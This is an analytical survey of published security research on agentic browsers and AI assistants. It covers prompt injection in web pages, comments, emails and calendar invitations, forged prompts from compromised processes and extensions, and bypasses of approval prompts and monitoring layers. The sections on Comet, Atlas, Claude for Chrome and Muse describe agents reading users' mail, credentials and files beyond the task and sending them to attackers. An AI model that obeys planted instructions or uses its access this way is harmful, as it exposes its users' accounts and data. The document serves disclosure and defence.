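Roesner and Kohlbrenner's central claim is that an agent with enough access makes the same-origin policy only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. An attacker normally has to find a browser bug to get past the policy, but with an agent like Atlas in Agent Mode, the attacker only has to find words that the agent will follow. If the agent ignored planted instructions 999 times in 1,000, an attacker who reached 10,000 users would still expect about ten successes.

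The claim seems right for theft and forged actions, but it seems to understate the risk to memory. An agent that never obeyed planted text could still store a false phone number and repeat it, because the number isn't an instruction. Ignoring planted instructions also wouldn't prevent plain mistakes, such as Atlas attributing one tab's facts to another.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner don't expect users to make up for an agent's weaknesses. In their tests, several agents asked for confirmation when faced with simple injections, which often stopped the attempt. But earlier research on browser warnings found that people don't reliably notice them or act on them, and that frequent requests for permission make people more careless. Their recommendations include isolating agents by origin, recording the source of everything an agent reads, and reserving some sensitive actions for the human user.

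The products that let their agents read and do the least came out best. Firefox sent the chatbot a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarize it. The browser wrote the request itself from a fixed template, left out any mention of frames, and displayed the full request in the chat. Text planted in a page could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the chatbot read a second site or type into a form, because Firefox offered no way to do either. For the same reason, Firefox couldn't compare prices across tabs or book a table, which are the jobs people want an agent for. The most capable products used the browser more or less as a person would, so they could read and act across sites as a person could.

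The table covers only the access that the browser provides, and a chatbot may have more of its own. In June 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researcher Florian Port had used a malicious page to attack a chatbot in Firefox's sidebar. The user had connected the chatbot to an email account, and the attack obtained a login code from that account. Firefox had passed very little from the page to the chatbot, but it was enough for the attack to exploit the chatbot's email access. Mozilla has since limited the length of some of the page text that Firefox includes in its requests to chatbots.

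### How much the table can establish

A "yes" in the table means that the agent performed the action at least once. The study gives no success rates, so a reader can't tell whether Atlas leaked the data nearly every time or only after many attempts. A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes", because an agent that does something in 20% of attempts still has about a 41% chance of not doing it in any of four attempts.

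The cause of a "no" also matters, because rewording a prompt may overcome a model's refusal but not a missing tool. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could see Firefox's entire request, so they knew that the browser was leaving the frames out. For Edge, they had to rely on Copilot, which replied that nothing in the page suggested any frames. That reply is consistent with the browser withholding them, but agents don't always describe themselves accurately. The cause seems less certain for Atlas in its ordinary mode. It sometimes included text from frames in early trials but never did in the official tests, so the restriction may have come from the model's behavior.

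Google describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, in which Chrome withholds frames from the model if their origins are unrelated to the user's task. Yet Gemini read the test frame, perhaps because Chrome classified it as related when the user asked about the page containing it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides this, or how well the decision stands up to malicious content.

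### How the companies responded

Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all seven companies more than 60 days before publishing. According to their paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the report and gave thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined it because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, which found Microsoft's Edge to be one of the safer products.

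OpenAI's objection to the evidence was reasonable, since the paper describes the injection used on Atlas as simplified. But the report was about a missing second line of defence, and a company that waits for a complete attack before examining the design will discover the problem only after the first line has failed.

The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. On the project's web page, updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution and warn particularly about Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts in web pages.

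### What has changed since the tests

The products changed during the study. Chrome with Gemini couldn't type into pages in the early experiments, but in late January Google released auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to update their results. Auto browse can also sign in to sites with saved passwords if the user permits it, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*. Google has since said that it stops for human approval before steps such as submitting a financial transaction or sending a mass email. Those approval requests would make some forged actions harder, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a leak through an ordinary-looking form.

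Edge now differs most from its row in the table. In May 2026, Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026) announced that Copilot could draw on past chats as well as open tabs, with the user's permission. The same update made page actions available to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, under the name Browse with Copilot. 凤凰网's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026) reported that by November the business version of Edge had an agent that works across several pages from the sidebar. In the study, Copilot could read every tab but could not act on what it read. That limit provided most of its protection, and subscribers with the new features no longer have it.

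Firefox still offers the chatbot sidebar. It also has a more capable assistant, Smart Window, in beta testing in the United States and Canada, which can use open tabs and browsing history if the user allows it, according to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*. Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window* says the assistant can't access passwords or payment details. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* says Mozilla tracks whether a conversation has touched untrusted content or private data so that it can restrict what the assistant does next.

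Comet is still on the market, but paying subscribers now need separate credits before its agent will control the browser, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser* (Cubbins, September 2026). *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, November 2026) describes a lawsuit about whether the setting that controls Comet's access to browsing history works.

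OpenAI has discontinued Atlas, the only product on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a theft. According to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser gets no more updates. The theft results don't establish whether its successors would leak data in the same way, but the successors can access at least as much data. The desktop app supports multiple tabs and website logins, and 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's open tabs and signed-in sessions. In the study, Atlas in Agent Mode couldn't read other tabs.

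## Published attacks that carried data from one site to another

Roesner and Kohlbrenner assumed that some prompt injections succeed, and they completed a theft on only one product. Security companies have since published attacks on many more products, using prompt injections that worked.

### How separate weaknesses become a leak

In January 2026, Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, set out a general model based on attacks it had carried out on several agentic browsers. The model has four trust zones:

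- **Chat context:** the conversation and the parts of the agent that run on the user's computer.
- **Third-party servers:** mainly those of the company that runs the language model.
- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites and documents.

Each tool an agent has can move data between zones. Trail of Bits groups the dangerous movements into four classes of violation.

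| Class | Data moves from | Data moves to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | The agent opens a stranger's web page or PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Browsing origins | Chat context, and often the model company's servers | The agent reads the user's mail |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Chat context | Browsing origins | The agent logs the user in to a site |
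| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Chat context | External network | The agent requests a web page |

Some of these "violations" are a normal part of an agent's job, which almost always requires opening pages and reading mail. The danger comes from combining them. INJECTION alone can make an agent give false answers. In one demonstration, a planted document led an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. INJECTION and CTX_OUT together let an attacker obtain what is already in the chat, such as the user's name.

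Adding CTX_IN produces a cross-site leak, in which the agent reads planted text on one site, fetches private data from another site where the user is logged in, and sends it to the attacker. Trail of Bits used this combination to take a user's name from one such site and, in another test, to learn the user's approximate location from personalized search results. In both cases, the data left through the agent's own requests.

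REV_CTX_IN lets an attacker change what happens in the user's browser. Trail of Bits built a page that made an agent silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own. An attacker could also fill the user's browsing history with visits to illegal sites.

The cross-site leak needs all three violations, so preventing any one of them would stop it. Nobody can reliably prevent INJECTION. CTX_OUT is hard to prevent because almost any request can carry information, and Trail of Bits found that it could usually get around existing limits on requests. CTX_IN is the easiest to prevent, because the developer can run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, so that the agent sees only what the public sees. But the agent then can't read the user's mail or order from their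 account, which is much of the reason for using an agent. Trail of Bits also proposes limiting an agent's requests according to the origins it has already read from.

### How far the comparison with older attacks goes

Trail of Bits compares its attacks with cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. The comparison fits well for an attack it demonstrated on Instagram, in which the attacker sent the user a direct message containing planted text. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages and leaked them. Instagram stored the attacker's text, much as a vulnerable site stores a malicious script, and the agent acted on it. The planted message and the private ones were on the same origin, so a rule against reading across origins wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading both.

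Trail of Bits calls its cross-site leak "functionally identical" to request forgery. Both attacks start outside the target site and use the cookie that the browser attaches to the request. In request forgery the attacker normally can't see the site's reply, but an agent can read the reply and pass it on.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to repairs. A bank's programmers can stop both of the older attacks by changing the bank's site. When an agent leaks data from that site, the site may have no flaw to fix, because it correctly answered a request from a logged-in customer's browser.

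### Three reports on Comet

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* described an attack on Perplexity's Comet that started with hidden instructions in a Reddit comment. When the user asked Comet to summarize the page, the agent took the user's email address from their Perplexity account and a one-time login code from Gmail. It then posted both on Reddit, where the attacker could read them and take over the Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which was developing a similar agent for its own browser.

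The agent moved data from two sites to a third, using the user's logins throughout. The one-time code was supposed to keep out anyone who couldn't read the user's mail, but the agent could read it. The attacker only had to be able to comment on Reddit and didn't need a website. The user had asked only for a summary of a Reddit page, so an agent with authority for that task alone would have had no access to Gmail.

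Brave reported the problem on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. Tests on 13 August suggested that a later fix worked, and Brave published its report on 20 August. Chaikin and Sahib later added that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack. Brave published a follow-up report in October on two more bugs, and Willison (2025) noted that it wasn't clear whether the companies concerned had fixed either one.

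LayerX, which sells browser security, reported another attack on Comet, called CometJacking, to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. The user only had to open a malicious link. Comet treated part of the web address as a request to its assistant, which had a memory of past activity and could be connected to the user's email and calendar. LayerX showed that the attack could steal all the messages in a connected email account and, in a separate demonstration, calendar invitations. Perplexity's check for sensitive data leaving the browser did not stop it. The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025) covered the findings on 4 October.

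CometJacking is closer to request forgery than the Reddit attack is, because the attacker supplied an address and relied on the user's existing access. It should also be easier to fix. Ordinary software can detect that a request came from a link before a language model reads it, and then ask the user whether to run it. Software can't as cleanly distinguish a Reddit comment that the agent should summarize from one that it might obey.

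Perplexity told LayerX that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable", which is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that copied a mailbox. Perplexity may have been unable to reproduce the attack, but LayerX doesn't mention this or report how often the attack worked.

Perplexity had seen similar attacks before it released Comet. It hired Trail of Bits to test the browser in April 2025, and the firm published the results in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (February 2026). The auditors worked out how the assistant's tools could move data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, then built five attacks using four techniques. In each attack, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The agent wrongly trusted claims on the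 page about who had given the instructions or why it should follow them.

One of the five attacks stopped working when the auditors made a trivial change to its wording. A malicious script usually runs whenever the conditions for it are met. Sensitivity to wording makes an attacker's success less predictable, but it also makes fixes harder to judge, because a company that blocks one version of the text doesn't know whether a slightly different version would succeed.

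Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But in July, Brave's researchers took a login code from Gmail through the released version of Comet. Both could be true if Perplexity had blocked the auditors' techniques but still let the agent open Gmail during an unrelated task. Within about four months, three teams reached users' email through Comet in different ways. Their results suggest that the main problem was the agent's access to email, and that blocking individual attacks would not fix it.

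### One attack on six products

In June 2026, LayerX published an attack that worked on six products: Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome, and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a malicious page, which presented the theft of login credentials as part of a game. Each agent copied the credentials from the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and gave them to the attacker.

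The credentials were for SSH, which programmers use to log in to other computers, so a real theft could have led to break-ins beyond the browser. LayerX used a harmless file in a test environment.

LayerX reported the attack to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the flaw, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic tried a patch that failed. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond. Mascellino (2026) repeated this account in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and contacted the companies, but reported no replies when the article appeared on 24 June.

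LayerX's result fills a gap left by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who had no injection that could complete a theft on Comet or Claude for Chrome. The attack succeeded on all six products, but this doesn't show that it works every time, because LayerX doesn't give the number of attempts and tested a page designed to succeed.

LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before reading data from a logged-in account, and argues that a simple question would have stopped this attack. That seems likely if the question names the account, since a user who asked for a puzzle would have reason to wonder why the agent needed their work repository. The question would be less useful when the task already involves the private account.

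### From email and social media to other accounts

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four reports that appeared within about ten days in July 2026. One described an attack that clearly crossed site boundaries. Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

In August, the security company Zenity presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat USA security conference. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two attacks on Atlas that started with a comment on the social network X. In the first, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter from an X post. The comment redirected the agent, which opened WhatsApp's website, read the user's contact list and sent fraudulent messages to everyone on it.

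In the second attack, Atlas filled an Amazon shopping cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase itself, but not from asking Amazon's shopping assistant to do it. The request reached the assistant with no sign that it had started with a stranger's comment on another site. In Surapani and colleagues' invoice example, the second agent also lacked the information needed to judge the request.

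These attacks carried an attacker's instructions from X to other sites, where much of the harm happened. The WhatsApp messages came from the user's real account, so recipients had more reason to trust them than messages from a stranger. The attack could succeed without sending any private data back to the attacker.

Zenity's attack on Claude for Chrome began with an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarize their latest messages, the attack copied the contents of the inbox and could share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. It could also take over the user's X and Slack accounts using verification codes it read in Gmail, much as Brave's attack had used the code from Perplexity.

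This task needed access to Gmail, unlike a Reddit summary. Restricting the agent to what the task required would have protected Drive, Slack and X, but not the user's mail. Protecting the mail would have required stopping the agent from sending it out. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

Zenity calls these "zero-click" attacks. The user doesn't have to click on anything malicious, but does have to give the agent a task that exposes it to the planted text. In the Claude case, the task was summarizing email, one of the most common requests people make of an assistant.

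On Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge, Zenity also reached programs or files on the user's own computer.

### Whether there was a bug to fix

Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and to OpenAI in January. Anthropic classified them as "informative" and OpenAI acknowledged them, but SecurityWeek reported that the attacks on both products were still unpatched in August. Atlas shut down days later, as scheduled. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies Zenity contacted issued fixes and others said the behavior was intended.

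Zenity partly agrees with the companies that called the behavior intended. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* notes that the attacks on Atlas required no software vulnerability and used only the product's intended abilities. In *PleaseFix*, Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026) calls the underlying problems "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bargury considers this a reason to change the design, but a company can cite it as a reason to close a bug report.

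An agent that can read untrusted text and act across accounts will probably remain open to new attacks after each patch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely and planned to use automated attack testing, further training and rapid fixes to stay ahead. This can reduce the number of successful attacks, and OpenAI did fix the one LayerX reported, but users remain exposed to any attack that OpenAI hasn't yet found or fixed.

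### The cases from November 2026

The most serious recent case involves Meta's Muse, a personal agent that works through accounts its user connects. Each user's agent runs on a separate cloud computer. A monitoring layer, Sentinel, is supposed to check everything the agent sends out, and the agent isn't supposed to have access to the connected accounts' credentials. Muse's developers said they designed the system assuming the agent might be under attack.

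On 20 November, the security company NebuSec published a demonstration of an attack that got past these protections. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), a malicious page opened by the agent could copy the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server, or alter them, without the user seeing a request for approval. NebuSec then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux operating system to take full control of the cloud computer, which gave it access to the user's saved files, the stored credentials and Sentinel.

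NebuSec crossed the boundary between a web page and one customer's private data, but it did not reach other users' computers, so the boundary between customers held. The stored credentials open the user's connected accounts, so an attacker who obtained them might no longer need the agent to move between those accounts.

The first part of the attack is troubling because Muse already followed the common recommendation to assume that the model will fail and put the protection outside it. NebuSec said each control worked as designed, yet the attack succeeded. An outside control helps only if it covers the route the data takes. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed all the weaknesses before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this.

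In a separate case that month, researchers got around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and reached a user's entire chat history, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. OpenAI patched the problem. This wasn't clearly a theft from one site by another, because a chat history belongs to the chatbot's own service, though it can contain material the assistant collected elsewhere.

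### Demonstrations and real thefts

A successful demonstration proves that a route from one site to another existed in the product when the researchers tested it, but the route may since have been closed. The reports on Comet give dates but no version numbers, which makes it harder to tell which users were exposed. Trail of Bits named no products in its January report, because the companies involved declined to coordinate the disclosure, so readers can't check whether those companies fixed anything.

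None of these reports gives a success rate. Researchers can record a video of an attack that worked only once, and they have little reason to publish failed attempts. The published cases are also a poor guide to which browser is safest. Comet appears often, but that could be because researchers tested it more, because it was easier to attack, or both.

Many of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. LayerX and Zenity sell protection against such attacks, and Zenity announced a $125 million investment in the same week as its conference presentation. Brave competes with Comet. Perplexity paid Trail of Bits to audit its own product, which gave the auditors access before launch. These interests are a good reason to distrust broad claims, such as LayerX's statement that CometJacking represents "a fundamental shift in the browser attack surface", but a weaker reason to doubt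 the demonstrations. Perplexity and OpenAI changed their products in response to some of the reports, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who work at a university, found the same kinds of access.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using a browser agent to steal real users' data from one site through another. Lists of AI incidents can make researchers' demonstrations look like real attacks. For example, OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in an incident database, has an AI-generated summary that describes Zenity's findings as "causing significant harm" to users, but the events it describes are the researchers' own demonstrations.

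The lack of a documented theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. The requests come from the user's own browser, with valid cookies, so the site that loses the data may record nothing unusual, and the user may see only the summary they asked for. The Hacker News notes that NebuSec didn't say in its account of the Muse case whether anyone accessed users' data before the fixes. Attackers may also have had little need for browser agents so far, since ordinary phishing still works and reaches people who don't use an agent. That would change as more people connect agents to their accounts.

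## Browser processes, extensions and local files

Most of the attacks described so far used text that a language model read and obeyed. An attacker can also send the agent a request that appears to come from the user. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't prevent this, because the request arrives through the same channel as the user's instructions, which the model is supposed to obey. Whether an attacker can reach that channel depends on how the browser connects its agent to the pages it visits.

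### How the agent connects to web pages

Lee and colleagues, who presented their study at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions with agents or AI assistants. They found the same basic design in all nine:

- **Page processes** display websites. The design treats them as untrusted, because any site may be hostile. The product usually adds a small program of its own, called a content script, to each page so that the agent can read the page and act on it.
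- **A privileged background process** runs the agent. It receives the user's requests from a task panel, sends them to the language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Websites' code doesn't run there. (Vibe spreads this work over other trusted processes.)
- **Message channels** connect the page processes to the background process. The browser's main process relays the messages.

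This design extends site isolation to the agent, so a hostile page that takes over its own process still can't tamper with the agent's process. But the content script runs in the page's process and has to communicate with the agent, so an attacker who controls that process can send the agent messages that look like the content script's.

### Forged requests and stolen storage

Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already taken over a page process by exploiting a memory bug in the browser when the agent visited the attacker's page. They then tried two attacks. In one, the compromised process sent the agent a forged request, as if the user had typed it into the task panel. In the other, it requested data that the agent had stored on the computer.

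Forged requests worked on eight of the nine products. They failed on WebPilot, which could only read and summarize certain pages. The storage attack worked on all nine. It obtained the access key for a language-model service from seven products and the user's chat history from five. It obtained both from Sider, an extension that had six million users.

An attacker who forged a request could do whatever the agent could do. On all eight products, the attacker could read content from other sites, and on BrowserOS, Nanobrowser and Eko, the attacker could also click buttons, enter text and open pages. Lee and colleagues used BrowserOS to take the abstract of a user's paper from a test copy of a conference submission site. They also used Nanobrowser to send a phishing email from the victim's Gmail account. The email was about recruitment because the stolen chat history showed that the victim had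 been looking for job candidates.

For comparison, they also planted text in web pages. Text that asked for a single action worked in 89% of trials on BrowserOS and 52% on Nanobrowser, but text that asked for several actions in sequence failed. They conclude that planted text is unlikely to achieve complex thefts. That may be true of these two products, but Brave, LayerX and Zenity all used planted text to lead other agents through several steps. A better reason to take forged requests seriously is that the attacker doesn't have to get the model to disobey its user.

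### Two root causes and four guidelines

Lee and colleagues trace the attacks to two mistakes. The products didn't authenticate user prompts, so the background process accepted a request without checking which part of the product had sent it. The products also didn't restrict storage by origin, so page processes could access data that only the trusted parts needed. In both cases, the developers had assumed that internal messages came from their own code.

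The study gives four guidelines:

1. **Check where prompts come from.** The browser's main process labels each message with the sender's origin, using its own records, and a compromised page can't change the label. The agent can therefore reject any prompt that didn't come from the task panel.
2. **Control access to storage.** Only trusted components should read it directly. A content script that needs a setting should ask the background process, which should return only items on an approved list.
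3. **Expose as little as possible.** Sider let its content scripts read the key to its language-model service so that they could check whether the service was available. The background process could have done this instead.
4. **Preserve the integrity of prompts.** Instructions in a web page shouldn't be able to override what the user asked for.

HARPA AI, another of the extensions, shows why protected storage isn't enough. It kept its data in a database protected by the same-origin policy, but its background process sent the data to a content script when the script requested it.

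The first three guidelines are conventional engineering. They give the deputy a reliable way to tell whose request it is handling, which Hardy's compiler lacked. The fourth concerns prompt injection. To address it, Lee and colleagues built a guardrail that keeps web content away from the component that plans the task and has a second language model compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request.

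In tests by Lee and colleagues, the guardrail stopped all the planted instructions, including 100 on BrowserOS. Hiding web content from the planner stopped 85 of those, and the second model blocked the other 15. Task success on BrowserOS fell from 20% to 14%, a drop the paper calls marginal, although the agent completed almost a third fewer tasks. On Nanobrowser, success rose slightly, from 27% to 29%. The planted text asked only for a visit to a web address, and the researchers adapted it to get past the products' existing defences but not the new guardrail.

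### How demanding the starting assumption is

Taking over a page process is much harder than writing a comment on Reddit, because the attacker needs a working exploit for the victim's version of the browser. Lee and colleagues used known flaws in an older version of Chromium, so their demonstrations wouldn't have worked unchanged on an updated browser.

But such flaws keep appearing. The paper counts 295 published vulnerabilities in Chrome between January 2023 and December 2025, including an average of about six memory-corruption flaws a month. At least one flaw every two months allowed an attacker to run code in a page process. Attackers could use each one until Google fixed it and the user installed the update.

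In an ordinary browser with site isolation, an attacker who has taken over a page process still needs a second flaw, usually one that lets them escape the sandbox, to reach other sites. In the products Lee and colleagues tested, the agent made the second flaw unnecessary. Planted text is probably the more common danger for ordinary users, because it needs no exploit.

After Lee and colleagues reported their findings, BrowserOS's developers moved prompt handling to a small server on the user's own computer. The researchers confirmed that an ordinary malicious page could send forged prompts to this server without exploiting a memory bug. According to the paper, BrowserOS has addressed the reported issues, but the other developers had not yet replied.

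Lee and colleagues chose browsers whose source code they could read, so the nine products don't include Comet, Atlas or Chrome with Gemini. Their results don't establish that the large commercial browsers made the same mistakes. Other researchers found similar mistakes by attacking from an extension.

### Extensions that give orders to an agent

Browsers let extensions change web pages, within the permissions the user grants, but an extension isn't supposed to command another extension or the browser. In 2026, LayerX showed that any extension could command Claude for Chrome, even one that requested no special permissions. Claude accepted messages from scripts running on Anthropic's site, claude.ai, without checking whether Anthropic or another extension had put them there.

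LayerX used a browser extension to make Claude share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository and send email as the user. In another test, Claude summarized the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the extension could supply it. When Claude refused to share some files, LayerX changed the wording on the page so that the sharing button appeared to do something harmless.

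LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about it and would remove the code that accepted the messages. The 6 May update left that code in place but added approval prompts in Claude's side panel, where other extensions couldn't click them. According to LayerX, the prompts didn't protect users who had set Claude to act without asking, and an attacker could start a session that behaved as if that setting were on.

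Manifold Security reported two more flaws to Anthropic on 21 May. One let any extension start nine predefined tasks by simulating a click on claude.ai. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of javascript* reports that both flaws were still present in the 7 July version. This access was much more limited than LayerX's, which allowed arbitrary commands, but the error was similar because Claude didn't check that a person had clicked.

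In September, the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on five products. Each product's assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. The attacking extension used two common permissions to inject its own code into that page. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the results.

| Product | Read local files | Use camera and microphone | Take screenshots | Read browsing history | Control the agent |
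|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Opera Neon | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The Chrome attack was already public. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it to Google in October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. Unit 42 explains that extensions are allowed to change Gemini's website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special privileges. Chrome also loaded the site in its assistant panel, where it had access to files, screenshots and the camera, but failed to stop extensions from changing it there.

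Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July and rated it much less severe than the Chrome one. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's account, though the company says it received a bounty for each. It reports demonstrations but no attacks on real users.

All these attacks require the user to have a hostile extension installed. That is a weaker assumption than a compromised page process, because it doesn't require a flaw in the browser's memory handling. Unit 42 notes that attackers have placed a growing number of malicious extensions in web stores, and that some have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent harmful updates to their existing users.

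An extension with permission to read and change every website can do a lot of damage without an agent. An agent adds more risk when the extension has few permissions, as in LayerX's case, or when the agent can reach things extensions normally can't, such as files on the computer.

### From a web page to the whole computer

Forever Security's next report, in November 2026, described an attack that crossed from the browser to the operating system. Claude Desktop is an agent that can run commands on the computer it is installed on, and its Dispatch feature lets users send it tasks from their phones. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that Dispatch also accepted tasks from a signed-in session on claude.ai. An extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore send Claude Desktop tasks as the user.

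In the test, the extension sent Claude a message that seemed to come from the user, asking it to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognize the package, but went ahead after a second such message. The requests for approval appeared on the page the extension controlled, so the extension approved them itself. The package then opened the computer's calculator, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker can run code. Within the limits of Claude's permissions, a real attacker could have stolen files or installed a backdoor.

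Dispatch also connects devices, so the researchers say an extension on a home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, though they didn't demonstrate this. They reported the flaw to Anthropic in May, and Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate. According to the researchers, Anthropic said in October that it would retire Dispatch by about the end of that month. In early November the flaw was still exploitable, and Anthropic said on its help page that some existing users could keep using Dispatch "for now".

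The approvals in this test failed because Claude displayed the approval prompts where the attacker could click them. LayerX recommends single-use approvals, each tied to a specific action. That would stop an extension from replaying an old approval, but the prompt also has to appear where only the user can reach it.

### PleaseFix and the calendar invitation

An attacker can reach local files without an extension if the agent can open them. In March 2026, Zenity published a group of attacks called PleaseFix. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one that began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, text planted in the invitation led the agent to browse folders on the user's computer, open sensitive files and leak their contents, without any further action by the user.

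Site isolation didn't apply because the files didn't belong to any website. A script on a web page can't normally open a local file, but a person can by entering the file's location in the browser's address bar. Comet's agent could do the same, although accepting a meeting doesn't require that ability.

TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks* reports that Perplexity fixed the problem by barring the agent from local file addresses. A timeline that Khushal reposted in the forum thread *PerplexedBrowser* dates Zenity's report to 22 October 2025 and the fix to 23 January 2026. In Zenity's announcement, co-founder Bargury calls the weakness "inherent" to agentic systems. The agent's tendency to follow planted text fits that description, but its file access does not, since Perplexity could remove it with a rule that doesn't depend on the model.

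The same rule would not protect information on a website. In a companion report, Zenity Labs showed that Comet could open the web version of a user's 1Password vault, reveal the stored passwords and send them to an attacker. The vault's lock didn't stop the agent because the user had already unlocked the vault in the browser where the agent was working. 1Password attributed the problem to the way Comet ran its agent, and Zenity says Perplexity fixed the underlying issue before publication.

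### Why an agent gets its user's permissions

An agent on a desktop computer normally runs with its user's permissions, as other programs do, and passes them on to any program it starts. If the agent runs a command to delete a folder, the kernel checks whether the user may delete that folder. The kernel has no record of whether the instruction came from the user, a calendar invitation or a browser extension.

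Page processes run in the browser's sandbox, but the browser's main process keeps the user's access because it has to save downloads and open files for upload. An agent that works through the main process can reach only what the browser's developers let it request. An agent installed as a desktop program may have no such limit. When Claude Desktop installed the test package, the package's code ran with the user's permissions, although the user had never heard of the package.

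Consent prompts limit this access less than they may seem to. For example, macOS prompts the user before an app first opens the Documents folder, but the app keeps that permission for later tasks. A user who approves the prompt so that an agent can read one contract may therefore have given it access to every contract in the folder.

### Separate accounts, workspaces and sandboxes

One remedy is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft began testing this in Windows 11 in late 2025, as a feature that was off by default. Each agent gets its own account, so Windows can apply different rules to the agent and the user, and record which of them opened a file. The agent works in a separate desktop session, called an agent workspace, while the user carries on in theirs. The user can allow or refuse the agent access to personal folders such as Documents and Downloads.

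A separate account would have limited the damage in the Comet and Claude Desktop cases if the agent had no permission to open the sensitive files. But it does not protect files the agent is allowed to read. An agent with access to the Documents folder and the internet can still send a document to an attacker, and Microsoft's guidance warned that text planted in documents could override an agent's instructions.

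macOS can confine a process to certain files and network connections, and Linux can run it in a container that shares little with the rest of the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, can run commands in such sandboxes. Some companies, however, are giving agents more access to the operating system. AI Central's *Open Sesame* reports that Samsung preloads Perplexity's Comet on the Galaxy S26, which made Perplexity the first company other than Google to get operating-system-level access on a Samsung device.

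Little public evidence shows how well agent accounts and workspaces withstand attacks. Researchers have studied sandboxes for programming agents more. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and finds that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with permission systems on a shared test. Rashidi checked the papers' claims against their abstracts but didn't repeat the experiments.

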